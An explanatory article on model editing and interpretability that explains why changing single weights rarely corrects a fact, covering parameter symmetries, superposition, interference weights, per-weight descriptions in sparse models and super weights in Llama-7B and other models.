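# Why large language models are not edited one weight at a time, and how they are edited instead

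## What a weight is, and what editing a model means

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. Repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the passage and running the program again produces writing. The program's behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters. These are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Several developers publish their models' weights as files, and anyone with a copy can change any number in it.

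Model editing means changing how a trained model behaves on a narrow matter, such as the name it gives for a country's president, without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers almost never do this by changing a single weight, partly because each weight is one number that plays only a small part in the model's computation.

### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Given the prompt "The president of Mexico is", a transformer splits it into tokens and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The embedding is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put the stream's length at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.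 At any point the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Numbers like these, which the model computes afresh for each input, are called activations, whereas the weights are the same for every prompt.

The layers run in sequence, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 of them. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, using several heads that work side by side. Each head computes three short lists of numbers from every token's residual stream, called a query, a key and a value. For each token, the head compares the query with the keys of that token and the tokens before it, and turns the matches into shares that add up to one. It then blends the tokens' values in those proportions, multiplies the blend by one more matrix and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. In the example, a head can carry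 something about "Mexico" forward to the position of "is", where the model makes its prediction.

The other part, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), handles each token separately. One matrix expands the residual stream, typically to four times its length. A nonlinearity then acts on each of the expanded numbers, called neurons. A simple nonlinearity replaces every negative number with zero. Without this step, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. The last matrix, the down-projection, brings the list back to its original length, and the model adds the result to the residual stream.

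After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's residual stream by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

Almost every weight is an entry in one of these matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers y by computing y = Wx. Output number i is yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + Wᵢ₃x₃ + …, so the weight Wᵢⱼ sets how strongly input number j counts towards output number i. In a model whose residual stream holds 4,096 numbers and whose MLP is four times as wide, each layer's down-projection has 4,096 × 16,384 weights, or about 67 million.

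### What changing one weight does

Adding d to the weight Wᵢⱼ changes output i by d times xⱼ and leaves the matrix's other outputs unchanged.

A matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) turns the input (4, 5) into the outputs 2×4 + 1×5 = 13 and 0×4 + 3×5 = 15. Raising the upper-right weight from 1 to 1.5 raises the first output by 0.5×5 = 2.5, to 15.5. The same edit changes nothing for the input (4, 0) and lowers the first output by 2.5 for the input (4, −5).

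So the size and sign of the effect depend on an activation that the editor does not control. The edit acts on every input for which xⱼ is not zero, whether the text concerns Mexico, a cake recipe or a sorting algorithm, and its only direct effect is to make one output number larger or smaller. If the matrix is a down-projection, that number enters the residual stream, and every later layer multiplies it by its own weights. The change to the number is easy to calculate by hand, but the only practical way to find its effect on the prediction, dozens of layers later, is to run the model.

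### Opening the file and knowing what to change

Changing a weight is mechanically easy. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, offers the weights of its large model *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* for download in safetensors, a plain format for storing arrays of numbers. A few lines of code can load one matrix from such a file, change an entry and save the result.

A person reading one weight a second, without sleep, would need about 222 years to read a model of 7 billion weights, which is small by present standards, and about 31,700 years to read one with a trillion. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and would take about 88,700 years. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that only some of its MLPs run on any given token, but reading just the roughly 104 billion weights used for one token would still take about 3,300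 years.

The lack of labels is a bigger obstacle than time. A computer can go through the whole file quickly, but a person who spent 88,700 years reading it would learn little. Each matrix typically has a name that gives its layer and role, but its rows, columns and entries have none. In ordinary software, a programmer could search for the line that sets the president's name because another programmer wrote it, but nobody wrote the weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the company's researchers design the rules of training, not the behaviours that emerge, and that the result is a dense web in which each neuron connects to thousands of others. Models also appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so there is little reason to expect an entry that stands for Mexico's president and nothing else.

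### Four things one can change

The smallest edit to a model changes a single weight. Most such edits make no measurable difference, but a handful of exceptional weights, called super weights, ruin a model's output when removed.

One can also change a pattern across a whole matrix. Here it helps to think in terms of directions, which are patterns across many activations, written as vectors. In a residual stream of only two numbers, (1, 2) is a direction. A stream can contain more or less of it, and the amount can't be determined from either number alone. A rank-one matrix links two directions. It is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so each entry is a number from the column multiplied by a number from the row. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 1) gives a matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), where the second row is twice the first.

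This matrix multiplies the column by a number that measures how much of the row's direction the input contains. For the input (1, 1), that number is 3×1 + 1×1 = 4, so the output is 4 × (1, 2) = (4, 8). For the input (1, −3), the number is 3×1 + 1×(−3) = 0, so the output is (0, 0).

Adding such a matrix to an existing one is a rank-one update. If the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) receives this update, its rows become (5, 2) and (6, 5). All four weights have changed, but the input (1, −3) still gives (−1, −9). The single-weight edit in the previous example would have shifted the first of those outputs by 1.5. Changing more weights can therefore affect fewer inputs, provided that the row vector matches the inputs one wants to affect and is at right angles to the others. A single-weight edit is also a rank-one update, but its row picks out one input number and its column picks out one output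 number, regardless of what those numbers represent. In the down-projection, a freely chosen column and row contain 20,480 numbers in total, which determine the change to all 67 million entries.

Activations can be changed without changing the file. While the model runs, added code alters the residual stream at some layer, for instance by adding a chosen direction to it. When the code stops running, the original behaviour returns.

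In further training, the developer chooses a goal and supplies examples or a way of scoring answers. An algorithm then determines which weights to change and by how much, making small adjustments in a great many matrices across the model until the scores improve. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of an earlier model, Kimi K3.

The research literature uses "editing" more loosely still. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the methods into those that modify a model's parameters and those that preserve them. The second group includes systems that keep corrected facts in a separate memory and insert the relevant one into the prompt. That may well be enough for a user who only wants the right name for the president, but the old fact stays in the weights.

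### How to judge an edit

Suppose a model still names Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, and someone edits it to name his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) uses this change of president to illustrate reliability, generalisation and locality. Asking the edited model where the president of Mexico was born would illustrate portability.

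| Test | Question to the edited model | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the edit works on the edited prompt | Who is the president of Mexico? | Claudia Sheinbaum |
| Generalisation: it works on rewordings | Who currently leads Mexico? | Claudia Sheinbaum |
| Locality: unrelated answers stay the same | What is the capital of France? | Paris, as before the edit |
| Portability: it carries over to inferences | Where was the president of Mexico born? | Mexico City, no longer Tabasco |

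Researchers put many such questions to a model and report the share it passes. Jung and colleagues call generalisation "generality", while *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "efficacy" for reliability and "specificity" for locality. Scoring also varies. *Merging Methods* counts the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks first, so a half-right name earns partial credit.

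Unlike the other tests, locality compares the edited model with the unedited one and not with the truth, so a wrong answer that stays wrong counts as a pass, and an unedited model gets full marks. A high score on one test is close to worthless without the others. In one of the trials by Jung and colleagues, an unedited Llama model scored 100% on locality and 28% on reliability. Yao and colleagues found the reverse when they trained selected layers of GPT-J, a model of 6 billion weights, on a set of invented facts called CounterFact. The edits worked on 99.9% of the edited prompts and 97.5% of the rewordings, but only 1% of the answers that should have stayed the same did.

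The result also depends heavily on which "unrelated" questions the tester picks. CounterFact uses questions about the same kind of fact as the edit. For an edit about Mexico's leader, that would mean asking who leads Brazil, which is a harsher check than asking for the capital of France. With a different dataset, whose unrelated questions came from a general collection, the same model trained with the same method kept 37% of its answers to those questions.

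Yao and colleagues introduced portability because rewordings often change only a few words, so they reveal little about whether a new fact affects the model's other answers. To test portability, they replace the subject with another name for it (the United Mexican States), reverse the question (which office does Claudia Sheinbaum hold?), or ask something that needs one further step, such as where Mexico's president was born. For the further step, they kept only questions whose second fact the model could already supply. If a model can give Sheinbaum's birthplace when asked about her by name but not when asked about Mexico's president, it has failed to connect the edited fact to the second one.

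All four tests look at answers to chosen questions. To detect damage spread thinly over everything else, researchers measure the model's predicted probabilities. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. To calculate it, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms, reverse the sign and undo the logarithm. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, as though it had been guessing among four equally likely options each time. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. A rise in perplexity on ordinary prose after an edit is a sign of general damage. *LOKI* (2026) also uses perplexity to score the correction of false statements, where a low figure on the text that the edit is meant to instil is a sign of success.

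Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, so it needs no correct answer. For each possible next token, the token's probability before the edit is multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability before to its probability after, and the results are added up. Identical predictions give zero. If a model choosing between two tokens gave them 90% and 10% before an edit and gives them 55% and 45% after it, the KL divergence is about 0.29, but a locality test that compares only the top answers would find no change.

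## Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

Suppose someone wants to correct the name that a model gives for Mexico's president by changing one weight. Unless they try weights at random, they have to know what the weight does. That depends on the other weights in the model, so they cannot learn it from that weight alone, just as nobody can tell what the number 40 in a recipe means without seeing whether it counts grams or minutes.

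The argument depends on its middle step, which can be proved with algebra because very different sets of weights can make up exactly the same model. But algebra alone can't establish how hard the model is to edit, since someone who has all the weights might still find that each one has a single, simple function. Only experiments on trained models can show whether that is so.

### Different weights, same model

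The order of the neurons in an MLP is arbitrary. For example, suppose an MLP has two neurons and one output, with input weights (1, 2) for the first neuron and (3, −1) for the second. The input (1, 1) gives the neurons the values 3 and 2. A nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero leaves both values unchanged, and a down-projection with the weights (5, 10) gives 5×3 + 10×2 = 35. If we swap the neurons, moving each one's input and output weights together, the rows of the first matrix become (3, −1) and (1, 2), the down-projection becomes (10, 5), and the output is still 10×2 + 5×3 = 35. The two versions give the same output for every input, but the weight in the upper-left corner of the first matrix has changed from 1 to 3.

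*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes of this kind, called symmetries, and points out that a large network has the symmetries of all its parts. The number of equivalent ways to order the neurons in an MLP with 16,384 neurons has nearly 62,000 digits, and every layer has its own set of orderings.

The size of a weight is not fixed either. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that, with the same simple nonlinearity, multiplying a neuron's input weights by any positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, input weights (1, 2) with output weight 5 give the same result as (10, 20) with 0.5. This rescaling doesn't work with the smoother nonlinearities used in Llama, Meta's family of open models,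 and in many other models. But most of these models have gated MLPs, which compute two expanded lists, apply the nonlinearity to only one and multiply the lists together entry by entry. The weights that produce an entry in the other list can still be multiplied by a number if the matching down-projection weights are divided by it. That number can be negative, so even the sign of a weight can change.

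The weights in an attention head can also change without changing the head's output. When a head compares queries with keys, the result depends on the product of the matrices that produce them. If each matrix were a single number, 6 and 2 would give the same result as 3 and 4. Many recent models transform queries and keys according to each token's position before comparing them, which rules out many of these changes. The matrices that produce the values and pass them on can still be changed in this way.

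In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) independently trained two small language models from scratch, using the same design, similar to OpenAI's early GPT-2, and then blended them weight by weight. The blend's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, was up to 4.35 higher than that of the originals, making its perplexity up to nearly 80 times as high. Weights at the same position in the two models evidently had little to do with each other. The researchers then lined up one model with the other, using changes that do not affect its output. Reordering its parts cut the excess loss to 1.58, and also rotating the residual stream cut it to 0.41. The remaining gap may reflect a real difference between the models or a failure to find the best alignment.

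### Rotating the residual stream

One can only reorder neurons, but one can rotate the axes of the residual stream by any angle. In a stream of two numbers, for example, suppose one component writes (3, 0) and a later component reads it with the weights (2, 1), so it receives 2×3 + 1×0 = 6. If one rotates both vectors by 45 degrees, the write vector becomes (2.12, 2.12) and the read vector becomes (0.71, 2.12). The later component now receives 0.71×2.12 + 2.12×2.12, which is 6 again, because the result depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and rotation preserves both. But the second reading weight now contributes three quarters of the total, whereas before the rotation it contributed nothing.

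In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that the same holds for a whole transformer. Any rotation works, but it must be applied to every embedding, every vector that a matrix writes into the stream and every vector with which a matrix reads from it, including those of the unembedding. If one layer used the new axes while another kept the old ones, the running sum would mix up their contributions.

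The proof must account for normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before the attention or MLP part reads it. Llama uses RMS normalisation, which divides the whole list by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size. A rotation leaves that size unchanged, so the rotation and the division can be done in either order. RMS normalisation usually also multiplies each entry by a learned scale. These scales would break the symmetry, but one can fold them into the matrices that read the result without changing the model's output. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction breaks the symmetry because it singles out one direction, the one in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by building the subtraction into the matrices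 that write to the stream, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMS normalisation.

They use the result to shrink models. With a suitable choice of axes, the last few entries of the stream carry little information, so one can delete the matrix rows and columns that correspond to them. They removed up to 25% of the 70 billion weights in Llama-2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on a set of test tasks.

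*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses rotation for a different purpose, to store each number in only 4 bits. A few of Llama-2's activations are far larger than the rest, and a 4-bit scale wide enough to cover them has little precision left for the others. Rotation spreads each of these outliers over all the axes, which removes them without changing the model's output. Anyone who had identified those entries as the model's most important numbers would not find them in the rotated copy.

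Rotating a model on a computer also introduces rounding errors. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a trained model with 200 million weights and a loss of about 3.02. The loss rose slightly on average, by much less than it differs between two training runs that start from different random weights.

### Axes that training favours

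One objection is that all this concerns models that could exist, while training produces an actual model with one particular set of axes, which may well mean something. This is a good objection for the neurons of an MLP. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the values before it and rotating them back afterwards can change the result. For example, a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (3, −3) into (3, 0). Rotating (3, −3) by 45 degrees first gives (4.24, 0), which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −3) instead of (3, 0). A neuron is therefore a better candidate for a unit with its own meaning than an entry in the residual stream is.

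Trained models have special axes in the residual stream, even though the algebra gives no axis a special role. In a typical layer of the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 entries had extreme values for some tokens. If the axes were arbitrary, large values would spread over all of them. The researchers ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors, so they suspected Adam, the algorithm used to train the model.

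The training algorithm Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and of the gradient's square. It uses the second average to scale the weight's step. Because Adam scales each weight separately, the result depends on the axes in which the weights are written. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes Adam as the dominant algorithm for training language models, although Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, which rescales whole matrices at once.

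Later experiments strengthen the evidence that Adam causes the outliers. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 with several algorithms and measured the kurtosis of the residual stream. Kurtosis measures how extreme the outliers in a set of numbers are, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The residual stream's kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with a relative of Adam that tracks only the squared gradients, and about 3 with plain gradient descent. When the team modified Adam to work in rotated axes, the outliers vanished and the models performed just as well.

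In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of identical small transformers after rotating the query and key matrices of one copy, which changed its weights but not the function it computed. With Adam, the two copies' outputs differed after one step by about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the products of the rotated pair's query and key matrices differed by 56%. With plain gradient descent, the rotated pair stayed as close together as the control pair.

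The axes of a trained model depend partly on how the developer trained it, but this does not make them meaningful. Kaul and colleagues found outliers in the same entries whatever the text, and suspect that these entries are by-products of the training algorithm that correspond to nothing in the input. Elhage and colleagues trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, and these models learned about as well as ordinary ones.

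Still, an editor works on one file, in which all the other weights have definite values, so each weight has a definite effect. The symmetries show that finding this effect requires looking at the other weights, but they do not show how complicated the effect is.

### Features that share the same numbers

A feature is a property of the text that a model tracks, such as whether it is in French or whether a quotation is still open. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, so their weights don't have single roles that a person could look up. For example, a neuron might be active both for French text and for dates. Changing one of its output weights to improve the model's French would then also change what the model predicts after a date.

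One possible explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A residual stream of two numbers has room for two features at right angles, but it can hold three if their directions are 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for dates and (−0.5, −0.87) for quotations. If only dates are present, a component that detects French by reading along (1, 0) gets −0.5 instead of 0. A nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero removes this error. If French and dates are both present, the component gets 0.5 instead of 1, and the nonlinearity does not correct it. The arrangement is therefore useful when features seldom occur together, but a weight that reads the first of the two numbers responds to all three features.

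When thousands of features are packed in like this, some unrelated ones end up connected. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic's Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such connections in a transformer with a single layer, 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its polysemantic neurons with a transcoder, a separately trained substitute that produces nearly the same outputs from 4,096 features, most of which are easier to interpret. They then calculated the virtual weights, which are the direct effects of each unit on each other unit, by multiplying the matrices between them. For example, to get the virtual weight from one token to another, they multiplied each of the 256 numbers in the first token's embedding by the matching number in the second token's column of the unembedding, then added up the products.

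The model has about 331 million virtual weights when written out in full. Training could not have set them independently, because two tables containing only about 2.1 million numbers determine the nearly 17 million virtual weights from tokens to tokens.

The team's main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to a next token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The model can still predict well because other contributions outweigh this one. Of the three paths to the output, the direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". None of them scores "E" highest, but "E" is the only continuation to which all three give a fairly high score.

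Turner and colleagues call connections that are irrelevant or harmful in this way interference weights. To find them, they used an approximation to KL divergence to estimate how much removing each virtual weight would change the model's predictions. For samples of the weights, they also measured whether removal raised or lowered the loss. A weight's size did not reliably predict its effect. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was the largest of its kind, but it affected the predictions only about a thousandth as much as the most influential connections from "IN". In other cases the largest virtual weights do help, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

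Removing the least influential 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), or a 1% rise in perplexity. The remaining 30% still number nearly 100 million, far more than the model's original weights. In a random sample, close to half of the virtual weights helped on average, if only slightly. So removing the interference does not reduce the model to a short list of meaningful connections, at least not in terms of these tokens and features. The researchers suspect that a better choice of units would give a shorter list.

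No single number in the file stores the connection from "IN" to "utions", so an editor cannot delete it by setting one number to zero. Changing one of the 256 numbers in the embedding of "IN" would weaken the connection, but it would also alter that token's connections to nearly every other token in the vocabulary and change the input to the attention and MLP parts.

The model in this study is tiny, has no normalisation and was still improving when training stopped, so its percentages may not apply to larger models. The "utions" example is reliable because it involves only tokens and does not depend on the transcoder's imperfect features. The evidence for large models is weaker. The team recalls that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together.

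### Testing weights one at a time

Virtual weights are products of a model's real weights. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied the real weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asking whether a short description can capture when a given weight matters.

Researchers set one weight in an MLP to zero, ran the model on a body of text and measured at every token the KL divergence between its predictions with and without the weight. They then gave the language model Gemini 3 Flash the places that accounted for the top 90% of the total effect, each with a few tokens of context on either side, and asked it to write a short piece of Python code that picks out such places, along with a one-line description. It made 100 attempts for each weight, and the researchers kept the best.

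To test a description, they restored the removed weight only at the tokens that its code picked out, and measured how much of the rise in loss this undid. Then they restored the weight only at the other tokens. A description passed if the first step undid at least 75% of the rise and the second no more than 25%. The code could pick out no more than half of all tokens, because otherwise code that picked out every token would pass. Under this limit, code that chose tokens at random would undo about 50% of the rise at best.

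One weight in a model of Python code was described as mattering at the words "import" and "from", and this description easily passed its test. Removing the weight raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at those two words undid the whole increase, while restoring it everywhere else undid none of it.

With 100 attempts, some descriptions will fit by luck, so the researchers tested the best ones on text not used to write them. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its average score over ten fresh samples reliably exceeds the threshold. They applied it to two sparse models, in which training forces nearly all weights to be exactly zero, and two ordinary dense ones. The sparse and dense models trained on short stories have the same design. The rates cover only nonzero weights.

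| Model | Passes on the text used to write the description | Passes on fresh text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

When judged only on the original text, about one weight in eight looks describable even in the dense models, but nearly all of that is due to chance. The two models of short stories make the fairest comparison, since Pythia-70m differs from the sparse models in much more than sparsity. The gap between them also fits the argument from symmetry. Rotating (3, 0) by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 2.12), which has no zeros, so training that requires zeros ties the model to particular axes.

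The ranking of the four models is more reliable than the exact percentages. When the researchers had other language models write the descriptions, pass rates moved by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking stayed the same. Some failures may also come from the descriptions rather than the weights. One weight in the Python model affects whether the model closes a quotation. No description based only on the current token worked, because the same mark can open or close a string, but code that could also use the preceding tokens passed.

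The rates in dense models may also be low because most of their weights have so little effect individually that there is hardly anything to describe. Among weights with a larger effect, 20% to 30% were describable in the sparse models and at most 3% in the dense ones, which suggests that small effects are not the whole explanation. But the dense models had few weights with a larger effect, and the sample from Pythia-70m contained none.

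In the sparse models, the input weights of a single neuron can have many different roles. One neuron in the model of short stories is active on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Some raise the neuron's activation at verbs of speech, others lower it at verbs of thought such as "believed", and one lowers it at "would" and "could". Several more respond to commas and full stops, and a few to particular words such as "as". Not all of these descriptions passed the test individually. Someone who knew only that the neuron detects verbs of speech would probably still misjudge what most of its input weights do.

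A weight is also called "describable" if one can tell when it matters, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress is not the same as knowing what it computes. The test compares the weight's actual value only with zero. Someone who wanted the Python model to import a different library would learn from the description that this weight matters at the word "import", but not whether to raise or lower it, by how much, or which library the model would then name. Most of the descriptions concern a single token or its immediate neighbours. A weight that matters at the word "president" would matter for every president, so correcting only the model's answer about Mexico's president would take something more selective.

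## What happens when one weight is changed

Changing a single weight doesn't make a model's output worse for nearly all weights, though people sometimes assume it does because the weights depend on one another. But removing a super weight can make the model write gibberish. Changing either kind of weight won't correct a single fact, such as the name of Mexico's president, because a typical weight has too little effect and a super weight affects every text.

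### Most changes make no measurable difference

Some of the evidence comes from pruning, which means setting many weights to zero to reduce the memory or computation a model needs. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 that removed 30% to 50% of the weights in pretrained models without retraining them. Performance collapsed abruptly past a certain point. The experiments removed the smallest weights first, so they do not show that removing other weights is equally harmless.

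Choosing at random is a better test of how much a typical weight matters. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran 100 trials on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, silencing ten randomly chosen MLP neurons in each. Silencing a neuron has the same effect as setting its 2,048 weights in one of the matrices to zero, so each trial in effect zeroed about 20,000 weights. On average, perplexity rose from 17.920 to 17.922.

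Slightly changing nearly all the weights at once also does little harm. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that rounding the weights and activations of Llama-7B to 8-bit numbers raised its perplexity on Wikipedia articles only from 5.68 to 5.83.

Changing one weight can have an effect too small to show up in a model's answers, as in the small models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested one weight at a time. Pruning also changes a model's internal features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports on sparse autoencoders trained on original and pruned versions of three small models. These autoencoders are separate networks that break a model's activations down into features. Features that were active often were less likely to survive pruning than rare ones, a pattern that was strong in 15 of 17 conditions.

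### The super weight in Llama-7B

Yu and colleagues, who coined the term "super weight", found one in Llama-7B. It is in the third layer's down-projection and connects neuron 7003 to entry 3968 of the residual stream. They set it to zero and tested the model on seven sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice, and on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they kept the super weight and removed 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight.

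| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

An accuracy of 35.1% is close to the roughly 30% that guessing would give on these tests. The damage is clearest on LAMBADA, where accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. In that test, the model has to supply the last word of a passage and cannot pick from a short list.

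In the third layer of Llama-7B, the gated MLP multiplies its two expanded lists together, which gives neuron 7003 an unusually large value, typically at the first token of the text. The super weight then multiplies this value, and the product is so much larger than the other neurons' contributions that it makes up nearly all of output number 3968.

The huge number stays almost exactly the same size through the rest of the model because later layers only add to the residual stream, an arrangement known as skip connections. It appears in the same place whatever the prompt. Yu and colleagues call it a super activation. Removing the super weight shrinks it by 75%.

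The super weight lowers the output probabilities of stopwords, which are common words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning. When it was removed, the average probability of "the" about doubled, that of a full stop rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the top prediction without the super weight was "the", at 9.0%.

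To find out how much of the damage comes from losing the super activation, the researchers left the super weight at zero but restored the activation by hand in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss, but perplexity stayed above 700. The rest of the damage presumably comes from other tokens, since the super weight acts on the same entry of the residual stream at every token. The 42% may be too high, because on two of the seven tests the reported score after this repair matches the intact model's to two decimal places, which would be surprising in a model that still predicts text so badly.

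The super weight is indispensable only in the axes that training happened to produce. Rotating the residual stream would spread entry 3968 over all 4,096 axes. The super weight's effect would then be split among 4,096 weights in the same column, each typically about one sixty-fourth as large as the original. Removing any one of them would do little harm.

### Looking for super weights elsewhere

A super weight is easy to find because it produces large activations. Yu and colleagues run a single prompt through the model and plot the largest input and the largest output of every down-projection. The position of a spike in the input identifies the neuron, which gives the weight's column, and the position of a spike in the same layer's output identifies the entry of the residual stream, which gives its row. They then set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the large activations have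 mostly gone.

"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" reports one super weight each in Llama-7B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two in OLMo-1B, four in OLMo-7B and six in Phi-3-mini, the most in any model examined. All were in down-projections, mostly in early layers. The four in OLMo-7B are in different layers, but all write to entry 269 of the residual stream. Training a model to follow instructions did not change the location of its super weights. Apple, where most of the team worked, lists how super weights arise during training as a question for future research.

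In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues at Amazon Web Services repeated the removal in ten models. For five of them, they used coordinates from Yu and colleagues, and all five collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951, and Mistral-7B's became too large to compute. Removing two of the four weights listed for OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, which suggests that a model can lose the ability to write and still rank a few given answers fairly well.

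In the other five models, removing two weights had no measurable effect. The researchers conclude that the damage does not occur in all language models, but they chose the weights by size and acknowledge that this method may miss the critical ones. A large weight has little influence if the activation it multiplies is small. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the five unaffected models, are bigger than those in OLMo-1B.

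At least one of the five models does have super weights. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-3.2-1B for activation spikes and found four, all in the column of neuron 1417. After they removed all four, the model produced repeated fragments of words when asked to solve 3x + 7 = 25. A version with randomly chosen weights removed solved the equation. The results for the other four models do not show whether they have super weights.

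### Training only the important weights

Removing a super weight is useless as an edit, and adjusting it only makes the model slightly better or worse in general, with no way to choose what it says about a particular subject. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3. With the best factor, the average accuracy of Llama-7B rose from 70.12% to 70.51%, and three other models gained 0.1 percentage points or less. The researchers chose each factor by its score on the same tests, so even these small gains may be partly luck.

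Subramanian and colleagues used a training algorithm to determine how to change the weights. They froze the rest of the model, trained only a chosen set of positions on about 2,250 ARC-Easy questions, and tested the model on other questions. They also trained each position's immediate neighbours in the matrix. For comparison, they trained randomly chosen positions in the down-projection matrices and, separately, applied LoRA to these matrices. LoRA changes a whole matrix by adding the product of two thin ones.

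| Part of OLMo-1B trained | Numbers trained | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| "Super weight" positions | 100 | 25.3% |
| "Super weight" positions | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| The same 4,096 positions and their neighbours | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.8% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so training the supposedly important positions destroyed what the model could already do. The loss on the training questions fell while perplexity on other text rose sharply. The same happened in OLMo-7B, where accuracy dropped from 73.3% to about 26%.

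It is less clear that these positions were super weights. The researchers give two accounts of how they chose them. When describing their methods, they say they ranked weights from all the matrices by size and trained the top 100 to 8,192. When discussing limitations, they say they trained the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had found from activation spikes. But Yu and colleagues found only two coordinates for OLMo-1B, and Subramanian and colleagues, who ran 1,000 passages through that model, found only 58 positions that ever produced the largest spikes. So at least 42 of the 100 positions in the smallest experiment, and nearly all of those in the larger ones, must have been chosen another way, most likely by size.

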